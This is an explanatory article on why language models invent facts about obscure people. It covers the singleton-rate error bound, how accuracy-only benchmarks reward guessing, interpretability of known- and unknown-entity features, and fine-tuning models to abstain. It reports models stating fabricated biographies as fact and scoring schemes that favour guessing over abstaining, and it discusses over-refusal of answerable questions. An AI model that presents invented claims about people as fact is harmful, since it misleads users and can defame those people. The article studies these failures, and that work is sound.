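# Training Models to Say "I Don't Know" and Grounding Answers in Sources: Questions about Specific People

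## Why do language models invent facts about little-known people?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and users ask them about other people, such as a scientist, a job applicant or a town councillor, and sometimes about themselves. The answers are mostly right for famous people, but when little has been written about someone, a model may produce a fabrication, which is a false claim about a person stated as fact, with no basis in the model's training data or in any source. Most of the research literature calls this "hallucination", which is a broader term.

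In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. The researchers also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong.

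The instruction in the birthday question made abstention an acceptable reply. Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence, as in "I don't know who that is". An explanation therefore has to cover both why the model didn't know the date and why it gave one anyway.

### What a model retains about a person

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure that uses them to assign a probability to every possible next word in a text. It contains no file on Adam Kalai or anyone else. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, a computer goes through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The result is a base model, which can continue any text plausibly. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights with far less data. Developers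 may give the model example conversations to imitate, or they may use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable.

After training, a biography remains only as a slight change in weights that the model also uses for everything else. Parametric memory is what a model can recall from its weights without looking anything up. Answering from parametric memory alone is called closed-book answering.

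Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how this memory forms. They trained a small model only on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthdate, a university and an employer. At first, the model learned only overall statistics, such as which universities are common and what a birthdate looks like. Its performance then stalled while the internal circuits that connect a name to its attributes formed. This stall lasted longer with more people, almost in proportion to their number. After it ended, the model began to attach particular attributes to particular names. At the same point, it also began to give overconfident wrong attributes for names that weren't in its training data, though with less confidence than for people who were. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that such inventions may simply come with accurate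 recall in current models.

Adding the missing people by fine-tuning worked badly in these experiments. Within the first few hundred training steps on new people, the model's recall of the old ones collapsed, while it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back into the training data undid only part of the damage. The model was tiny by current standards, so the effect may differ in size in a commercial system, but the result fits the common experience that fine-tuning is a poor way to add new facts.

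Facts about people, such as birthdays, don't follow rules that a model could use to fill gaps in its memory. Spelling mostly follows rules, so a model that has seen enough English will spell a rare word correctly. But nothing about the name Adam Kalai indicates his birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to learning from pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled pictures, but no number of pictures will teach it to predict an animal's birthday. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary, meaning that a model can't work them out if they weren't in its training data.

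### A floor under the error rate

The same group turned this observation into a theorem in the 2025 preprint. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives the current version. Under the theorem, a base model's error rate on a given kind of arbitrary fact is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

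Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday. For 200 of them, that statement is the only mention of the person's birthday anywhere in the text, in an obituary perhaps. The other 800 repeat the birthdays of better-known people, say 100 people with eight mentions each. The once-seen share, which the authors call the singleton rate, is 200/1,000, or 20%. (The divisor counts statements. Counting people would give 200 out of 300, which is a different quantity and not the one in the theorem.)

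Facts seen once set the error rate because they indicate how much is missing from the training text. The theorem builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next draw will be something not seen at all. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species recorded only once, about one in five further sightings should be of a species new to the list. Likewise, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday the training text never gave. Any date the model produces for them has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. The unavoidable errors concern these absent people, since a model could in principle memorise all 200 facts it saw once.

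Stated in full, the theorem says that with probability at least 99%, any method of training on *N* examples yields a model whose error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta .$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, and *E_c* is the set of possible wrong answers to question *c*, which for a birthday has 364 members. The second term is therefore about 0.005. The third term is an allowance for chance, and it is large when *N* is small. At *N* = 1,000 it is about 2.4, which makes the lower bound on the error rate negative, so the example above illustrates the rule but proves nothing about a corpus that small. At a hundred million statements with the same 20% singleton rate, the allowance is only about 0.015, and the lower bound is 18% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also construct a model with δ = 0 whose error rate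 at that size is at most about 20.1%, so the bound is close to tight.

The proof relates generating text to an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. The model acts as a sorter by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a threshold probability (1/364 for birthdays), and it is tested on an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. The proof shows that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate as a sorter. If a person is absent from the training data, the model's output cannot depend on that person's birthday, so the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the date as if it were drawn at random after training. No sorter can then do better than a coin toss on average, which is an error rate of one half. Doubling that rate means the model errs on essentially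 all questions about absent people.

The last term in the formula, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration: the gap between how often the model's own output falls among the responses it gives a probability above the threshold and how often real text does. A program that always outputs "I don't know" never makes an error, and the theorem allows this because such a program has a large δ. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever it is not zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the training text better. A base model therefore abstains about as often as its training text does and fills in dates the rest of the time. Under the theorem, errors are inevitable only for a model calibrated in this sense. Fine-tuning can break this calibration, and it should if the goal is to avoid invented facts.

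The theorem also assumes that each correct answer is a uniformly random pick from the possible ones, independent of the answers to other questions. Each fact must have only one wording, the training text must contain no errors, and questions must arrive in the same proportions as in that text. A day of birth fits the first condition almost perfectly. Birthplaces and occupations fit it less well, since a name is often a clue to a person's country. The condition about proportions is the least realistic. Somebody who asks mainly about neighbours and colleagues is asking about more obscure people than those in the training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect error rates above the floor when that condition fails. They also concede that the share of facts seen only once in training does not explain every error. Academic publications usually appear in many places, yet models have been notorious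 for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing facts less reliably than databases.

Experiments broadly support this relationship. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts about films. As they raised the once-seen share from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The rate stayed below the once-seen share because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose. They then fine-tuned four older language models on 10,000 invented biographies and again found fewer false statements when fewer biographies appeared only once.

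In their most telling test, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training made one small model worse calibrated and cut its false statements by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, whose architecture is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition made matters worse and early repetition helped by only 8 to 10%. So the theory is right that calibration is important, but it doesn't yet give developers a way to make use of it.

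A wrong answer does not always mean that the model lacks the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the passage that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. Obscurity reduced recall much more than storage. Between the most and least visited pages, Gemini 3 Pro's storage rate fell from 99.5% to 94.5%, and its recall of stored facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. When the models wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, they could recall 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not otherwise produce.

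Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as "stored" after one success but as "known" only after four. Anyone with facts on Wikipedia is also well documented compared with most people. A model can't recover a private individual's birthday by reasoning if it never appeared in the training text. But if the model's first answer about a minor public figure is shaky, the right response may be to try harder before giving up.

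### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

A base model's errors come from imitating text, so fine-tuning is the natural place to remove them. Whether it does depends on what developers measure. Given *N* questions that each have one right answer, a system gets *C* correct, gets *W* wrong and abstains on *A*, so *C* + *W* + *A* = *N*. The table below shows an invented result for 100 questions about people, with separate rows for questions the system could have answered correctly and questions it could not.

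| | Correct (*C*) | Wrong (*W*) | Abstained (*A*) | Total (*N*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could have answered | 45 | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| Could not have answered | 0 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| All questions | 45 | 18 | 37 | 100 |

Accuracy is *C*/*N*, here 45%, and the fabrication rate is *W*/*N*, here 18%. *W* also includes errors that the model copied from a bad source or transferred from another person, because a grader who sees only the answer cannot tell where an error came from.

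A third figure, *W*/(*W* + *A*), is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the system did not get right. In the table it is 18/55, or about 33%. It shows what a system does when it has no correct answer to give. Some benchmarks call it the "hallucination rate", which can be mistaken for the share of all questions answered wrongly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge across many fields, reports an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5. These add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both be shares of all questions. If the 81% is *W*/(*W* + *A*), GPT-5 answered about half of all the questions wrongly.

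Over-refusal, the opposite failure, is declining a question that the system could have answered correctly. Its rate is the number of such refusals divided by the number of questions the system could answer correctly, which is 12/60, or 20%, in the table. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists a similar measure as the over-conservativeness score, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls its version the over-abstention rate, the fraction of answerable queries on which a model abstains. These rates depend on which questions count as answerable. Kalai's birthday has an answer, but a model that has never seen it is right to decline, and a measure that counts every question with a known answer would mark that abstention as a fault. Finding out what a model can answer requires testing it, and the recall experiments show that the result depends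 on how thoroughly one tests it.

### Why accuracy rewards a guess

Suppose the developer of the system in the table makes it answer every question. Of the 37 questions it had abstained on, it now answers 12 correctly and 25 incorrectly. Its accuracy rises from 45% to 57%, which improves its score on any leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, but its fabrication rate rises from 18% to 43%.

Scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing, because a correct answer earns one point while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but under its grading guide an unhelpful abstention could still score below a fair answer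 containing invented details. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, 20.6% to 16.0%, but it got 76.8% of the questions wrong, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini.

Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives fine-tuning, even where techniques exist to reduce it, because developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. Their account of the incentives is hard to fault, since they show that a developer who cared only about the headline score would have had a reason to keep a model that guessed. It is weaker as an explanation of what developers actually did, because they do not trace any developer's decision to keep such a model.

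Penalizing wrong answers is an old remedy, familiar from school exams. The paper adds that the question itself should state the penalty, which it calls an open rubric. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L*, then answering with probability *p* of being correct raises the expected score only when *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* is positive, or *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 3 it is 75%. In the invented table, a penalty of 1 gives the abstaining system 45 − 18 = 27 points and the guessing system 57 − 43 = 14, which reverses their order. (Similar rewards can also be used in training.) Because the question states the penalty, the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, and people don't have to agree on one correct penalty for every use.

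An experiment tested the effect on incentives by giving four leading models a simple safeguard, in which the model generates two answers, judges whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, with Gemini 3 Pro dropping from 0.71 to 0.61. Under an open rubric with a penalty of 1, it raised all four scores, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55. Scores also rose at zero penalty, but the safeguard there picked the better of the two answers and never abstained, so that result is little evidence about abstention. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question, even though the prompt had told them the stakes.

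Open rubrics are limited because, as the authors acknowledge, people seldom attach a scoring rule to a question. A user who asks when a local politician took office expects the system to work out for itself how bad a wrong answer would be.

This diagnosis suggests two remedies. Abstention training uses fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but leaves the gaps in its parametric memory unfilled. Retrieval grounding addresses those gaps by fetching documents at answer time and tying the claims in the answer to them. A reader can then check whether each is a supported claim, one that the cited document states or entails. A supported claim can still be false if the document is wrong. *NanoKnow* (2026) provides some direct evidence that documents compensate for gaps in memory. It found that a small model called nanochat was more than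 twice as accurate closed-book when the answer was frequent in its training data as when it was rare, and that supplying relevant text made accuracy depend less on that frequency. But retrieval doesn't remove the need for abstention because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails to yield a confident answer. Searches for little-known people will often fail in this way.

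## Can a model tell which people it knows?

A model can answer questions about celebrities and decline questions about strangers only if its internal computation differs between the two. Anyone who has a model's weights can look for that difference in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word. Researchers often describe activations in terms of features, which are patterns of activations that tend to appear along with something a person can name, such as basketball or a first name.

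### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and used it to map which features strengthened or weakened which others on a given question. Because the stand-in is imperfect, they then changed the corresponding features in the real model and checked whether its answer changed as the map predicted.

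One of the questions was which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku does not recognise the name. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside any conversation, it continued with "pickleball", much as a base model would. When a user asked it the question in a conversation, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

In the second case, the map showed two groups of features with opposing effects. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, while a group that the researchers labelled "can't answer" pushed it more strongly towards the apology. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate the "can't answer" group directly, so the model declines by default, whatever the question. The parts of the name, together with a general feature for first names, also activated "unknown name" features,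 which strengthened the "can't answer" group further.

The default is the same for Michael Jordan, but Haiku also has features specific to him. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball". On this account, Haiku needs no separate detector for missing knowledge, because it declines whenever the "known" features stay inactive.

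Changing the features' activity mostly confirmed the map. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and interesting effects generally required changes much larger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean they have found only part of the mechanism. They got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are drawn from those successes.

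### A familiar name and an unknown fact

The same study shows how this mechanism goes wrong. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan question were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited "can't answer". None of the known-answer features was active for Batson. Haiku eventually declined the Karpathy question when the researchers strongly suppressed these features, and it invented an answer to the Batson question when they activated them. The known-answer features therefore respond at least partly to the name, whether or not the model has the particular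 fact. Once they inhibit "can't answer", the model gives a plausible answer.

If other models work this way, they are most likely to make up facts about people with a modest public profile. These people's names appear in the training data often enough to seem familiar, but details such as their birthdays or early jobs hardly appear at all. A model would still default to saying it doesn't know when asked about a complete stranger, and it could recall most facts about a celebrity.

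Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar gap with institutions and places. For the least prominent ones, models answered 30% of questions about names correctly and 26% of questions about founding or opening years. For the most prominent, the figures were 73% and 47%. Thousands of texts mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened, so familiarity grows faster than knowledge of the date. (The most prominent group had only 39 questions, so the size of its gap is uncertain.)

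### Recognition features in other models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found signals of this kind in Google's Gemma 2, a family of smaller open models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, to look for features that were active almost only for known entities or almost only for unknown ones. The best features worked across all four types of entity. One known-entity feature responded to LeBron James, and its unknown-entity counterpart responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

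To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers changed the activations *x* at the end of the name and of the question to

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d ,$$

where *d* is the direction in activation space that corresponds to the feature and α sets how strongly to push. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the model's ability to write in that direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly on average, although it did make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

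The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, copy facts from the position of the name to the position where the answer begins. Turning up the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was known.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Fine-tuning had apparently connected an existing recognition signal to a new behaviour. This is encouraging for abstention training, which may not have to create such a signal from scratch. But their method leaves out the hardest cases, because they discarded every entity for which the model got exactly one fact right, and those are the ones most like Karpathy. They also looked for a feature that separates correct from incorrect answers when the model does respond. Given a random correct answer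 and a random wrong one, the best feature ranked them in the right order 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That test contained no people, because the model declined nearly every question about players.

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity and correctness for the same people, using four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model family. The questions asked who someone was, for 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. A simple classifier applied to the activations ranked a famous name above an invented one at least 99% of the time in every model, and it did equally well with famous and obscure real athletes. But when all five of a model's answers about an athlete had to be correct, the smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly and the largest described 19. A more lenient standard raised these counts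 to 6 and 33. Within the famous group, no measure of the activations reliably separated correct from incorrect answers.

The Bielik models also rarely used the signal, declining only twice in 2,520 answers. Brzezinka's follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), covered twelve models from four families. It found that the largest models of three families never declined in 1,600 answers each, although classifiers could separate real from invented names in all of them. Only Google's Gemma-4-12B declined. Pushing its activations towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them the other way cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then fluently invented biographies. Random pushes of the same size never produced a refusal and mostly ruined the output.

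Gemma's refusal rate also depended on the kind of question, at 52–64% for real people but only 3% for cities. This suggests that Gemma learned to be cautious about biographies, in addition to any check of whether it knows the answer. A familiarity signal therefore helps users only if training connects it to abstention.

### How many people do models recognise?

These experiments used small models and mostly clear-cut names. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) report a much broader survey, NameRank, which measured recognition from models' answers. They asked 36 models, without search, one open question about each of 4,685 people, software projects, papers and other named things. The question gave the name and a short description, such as a role, employer and field, and invited the model to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the entity.

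Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged each reply against a reference text. It gave credit only for a specific, true fact that the replying model could not have guessed or taken from the description. Each person's score is the share of the 36 models that earned credit. One such fact is enough, so a high score doesn't mean the rest of the biography is right. As a check, the researchers ran the same process on invented people.

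| Group | Average share of models that recognised each person |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 98% |
| Originators of named AI methods | 65% |
| Computer science faculty | 55% |
| Authors of award-winning papers | 53% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 12% |
| Listed authors of the DeepSeek-V3 report | 10% |
| Listed authors of the GPT-5 system card | 9% |
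| Invented people | 2% or less |

Li and Shi argue that models recognize people for named work that others write about, and that a credential alone contributes little. In seven of ten pairs of a creator and a creation, the creation scored higher. Citation counts explained only about a fifth of the variation in researchers' scores. Even the lowest-scoring groups of real people are named on medal lists or widely read technical reports, so most private individuals would presumably score no higher.

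The order of the groups is more reliable than the percentages. When GPT-5.1 graded a sample of the same answers, the order stayed the same, but the grading was much stricter, and the recognition rate for computer science faculty fell from 58% to 28%.

Common names appear to make recognition less likely. In Li's earlier benchmark, models recognised computer scientists with common East Asian names 22.6% of the time and those with uniquely spelled names 44.6% of the time, after allowing for citations. Li also mentions that only 57% of models recognised Eric Mitchell, a lead author of a widely used training method. Web results for that name mostly concern a film director and other professionals. Part of the measured gap may be an artefact, because the citation database credited some researchers with the work of namesakes in chemistry or medicine, which would make people with common names look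 better known than they are. Asking in Chinese changed no group's average by more than four percentage points, so the language of the question does not explain the low scores of Chinese competition winners.

Models respond very differently to names they don't recognise. Li and Shi found one group of models that often replies "unknown" and another that never does, instead giving a confident biography for everybody. About a third of the roughly 128,000 replies that were not refusals earned no credit. These included vague answers as well as fabrications.

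Li's earlier benchmark includes very obscure questions about institutions as well as researchers. Of the questions each model failed to get right in this group, GPT-4.1 answered 98–99% wrongly instead of declining, compared with 3–4% for the small versions of GPT-5. The share was 89–97% for Google's smaller Gemma models and averaged 11% for Anthropic's Claude models. The large difference between GPT-4.1 and the small GPT-5 models, which come from the same developer, suggests that training decides much of this behaviour.

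### Asking the model directly

A user can't inspect activations but can ask a model how well it knows somebody. Li and Shi tested this with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They showed each model 3,350 pairs drawn from 400 real and 30 invented names and asked which of the two it knew more about. It could also reply that it knew both equally or recognised neither. From the choices they calculated a strength *s* for each name, such that, ties aside, a model picks name *i* over name *j* with probability

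$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j} .$$

Averaged over the three models, this ranking had a correlation of about 0.83 with recognition across all 36 models, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Each model's ranking was nearly unrelated to how well that model had described the names it knew, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.04. The three rankings also correlated with one another at about 0.90. Li and Shi conclude that the rankings reflect how famous a name is in general, which the models pick up from similar training text, rather than what each model can recall.

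The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It covers only names the model already knows, while abstention depends on telling known names from unknown ones. The measure of a model's own record is also poor, because it scores a single answer by how much of a reference text the answer covered, which depends on how detailed the text was. Li and Shi themselves warn that these scores do not measure depth of knowledge across names.

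When models knew only one of the two names in a pair, they picked it 63–74% of the time, picked the unknown name 9–14% of the time and abstained on most of the rest. Fame could explain much of this, because the known name is usually the more famous one. A better test is the 109 pairs in which the unknown name was more famous, since a model that reported only fame would pick that name. The models picked it at most 9% of the time, abstained in 35–64% of cases and otherwise mostly picked the name they knew. The sample is small, but it suggests that the models' replies contain some information about what they know.

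The models were also good at rejecting invented people. Across 684 pairs of an invented and a known name, a model preferred the invented name only once. Models can do worse when asked about one name at a time. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of invented names as specific individuals. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

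Asking a model how well it knows a person is therefore a reasonable way to catch unfamiliar names, but a poor way to check whether a particular claim is true. Haiku could correctly report that it knows of Andrej Karpathy and still attribute the wrong paper to him. A question about confidence has to be about the specific claim, and even then the answer is generated text that may not reflect the model's internal signals.

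A model may have a usable internal signal for which people it knows even if its self-reports are poor. In Gemma 2, adding the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time, while adding the known-entity feature only slightly shifted its yes-or-no reply about whether it knew an entity. NameRank used only the text that commercial models produced, so it could not test what their activations contained.

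A developer can read those activations before the model writes anything. In Brzezinka's follow-up, a classifier doing this ranked real and invented names correctly 86–93% of the time, depending on the model. Part of that may come from spelling, since a classifier given only the letters of the name reached 79%. Generating five answers and measuring how much they disagreed was a more consistent way to predict whether an answer about a real person or place would be wrong, ranking cases correctly 76–81% of the time in all four models tested. Checking the activations takes little enough computation to do on every question and could be used to decide when a system should search, but disagreement between answers comes closer to testing whether the model knows the specific fact.

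## How is a model taught by example to say it does not know someone?

Fine-tuning on examples of when to abstain can connect a model's familiarity signal to abstention. The right reply depends on what each model can recall, so a developer has to test each model first and write its examples to match the results.

### Sampling, labelling and rewriting

The developer starts with a large set of questions and their correct answers, and has the model answer each question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The share of the model's answers that are correct is an estimate of how well it knows the fact. If that share is at or above a chosen threshold, the developer treats the fact as known and uses a correct answer as the training target. Otherwise, the target is "I don't know". The developer then trains the model to imitate these targets, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

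Suppose you ask a model ten times where Marie Curie was born and ten times where Blaine Willenborg, a former tennis professional, was born. It might answer correctly nine times for Curie (Warsaw) and twice for Willenborg (Miami).

| Threshold | Target for Curie (9 of 10) | Target for Willenborg (2 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Warsaw | Miami |
| 0.5 | Warsaw | I don't know |
| 1.0 | I don't know | I don't know |

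With a threshold of 0.1, the model learns to answer both questions, including one it usually gets wrong. With a threshold of 1.0, one wrong answer is enough to teach it to decline a question about Curie that it nearly always gets right. Raising the threshold therefore reduces fabrication but increases over-refusal.

A low threshold also makes it easier for lucky guesses to count as knowledge. A model that picks at random among five plausible nationalities has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten tries, so at a threshold of 0.1 the developer would usually label the nationality as known. At 0.5, that would happen only about 3% of the time. Birthdays are much harder to guess, and even at 0.1 fewer than 3% would be labeled as known by luck.

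Preference training uses the same labels but gives the model two replies to each question, one marked as better. At a threshold of 0.5, "I don't know" would be marked better than one of the model's wrong cities for the Willenborg question. For the Curie question, "Warsaw" would be marked better than "I don't know". A method such as direct preference optimisation then raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. The Curie pair directly discourages over-refusal, whereas a supervised example only gives the model a reply to copy.

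### Two early versions

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) labelled each question as known or unknown by checking a single answer from the model. If the model had sampled that answer at random, Willenborg's birthplace would have counted as known a fifth of the time. The main version of the method kept the correct answer in every training example and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. A variant replaced the answers to unknown questions with phrases such as "It is not known".

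An early LLaMA model from Meta that was trained this way replied that it did not know what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in. The same model fine-tuned only on true answers replied that he worked in music, although DuBridge was a physicist. The model trained to say it does not know still correctly gave Jacobo Zabludovsky's occupation as journalist. On the types of fact covered in its training, the 13-billion-parameter version answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right. With ordinary fine-tuning, it answered every question and got 67% right.

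The ten samples and the threshold of 0.1 come from *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 8,000 trivia questions, chosen so that the model had answered about half correctly before training. They then measured how often it declined questions it still could not get right, and how often it declined questions it had previously answered correctly.

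| Method | Declined when it could not answer | Declined when it previously could |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 34% | 13% |
| Threshold of 0.1 | 48% | 10% |
| Threshold, with confidence in words | 59% | 11% |
| All ten samples | 68% | 16% |

The third method began known answers with a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that", chosen based on the share of samples that were correct. The fourth dropped the threshold and put all ten samples into the training data, replacing each wrong one with an apology. The question about Curie would contribute nine answers and one apology, and the question about Willenborg two answers and eight apologies. Both methods preserve the difference between facts the model nearly always recalls and facts it rarely recalls, which a yes-or-no label discards. The confidence phrases struck the better balance, making the model decline many more unanswerable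 questions with hardly any increase in over-refusal.

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate replies to 1,320 requests for things like summaries, code and creative writing. The average rating was 8.62 out of 10 before training and 8.56 to 8.61 afterwards, so the drawbacks of this training mainly affect factual questions.

### What a model falls back on

Relabelling works even though the model never trains on most of the people users will ask about. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation. When a training question concerns something the base model doesn't know, nothing in its weights links the question to the right answer. It can still reduce its training error by learning one blind guess that does reasonably well across all such questions. They write this guess as

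$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i),$$

where *D*<sub>unf</sub> is the set of unfamiliar training examples, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the target reply for example *i*, and *L* is the training error. *P* does not depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning, the best *P* simply matches how often each reply occurs among the unfamiliar examples. If 30% of the unfamiliar people in the training set are American, the model learns to call an unfamiliar person American about 30% of the time. If every target is "I don't know", it learns to say that instead. The hypothesis is that the model also falls back on this guess when a user asks about somebody new.

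An experiment tested this by training two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For unfamiliar questions, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D in one training set and split evenly between B and C in the other. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over A to D, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

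The short-answer experiment used trivia questions and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six of twelve sampled answers were wrong. One model was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. A second was trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. A third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions, and its abstention rate did not vary with familiarity. This control shows that the effect depends on which questions are paired with "I don't know", not just on how many are. Mistral 7B behaved similarly, and reinforcement learning also led to abstaining on unfamiliar questions when its rewards favoured abstaining over a wrong answer.

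Biographies are harder to relabel. A model may have learned someone's profession but not their birthplace, so a good target would have to leave out exactly the details it hasn't learned. Kang and colleagues avoided writing such targets by using reinforcement learning. A second model, called a reward model, estimated which facts in a biography were true, adding 2 points for each true fact and subtracting 3 for each false one. The training set had 104,539 people and the test set 5,000 others.

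The reward model also learns a default score for unfamiliar claims. If most of the unfamiliar claims in its training data are true, it will score such claims as true and so reward made-up ones. This happened with a standard reward model trained on biographies by GPT-3.5. It greatly overestimated the scores of biographies of unfamiliar people. A "conservative" reward model was instead trained on the output of Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. Llama 2 7B's claims about unfamiliar people are mostly false, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

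In an earlier version of the paper (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), an average of 47% of the facts in the model's biographies were true after supervised fine-tuning on the opening sentences of Wikipedia entries. Reinforcement learning with the standard reward model raised this to 50%, and the conservative one raised it to 59%. This last model produced at least as many true facts as the supervised one and considerably fewer false ones. For summaries of films and books, the corresponding figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. So the method worked much less well for people, and about two in five biographical facts were still false. The model learned to write less about people it didn't know, rather than to decline to write about them.

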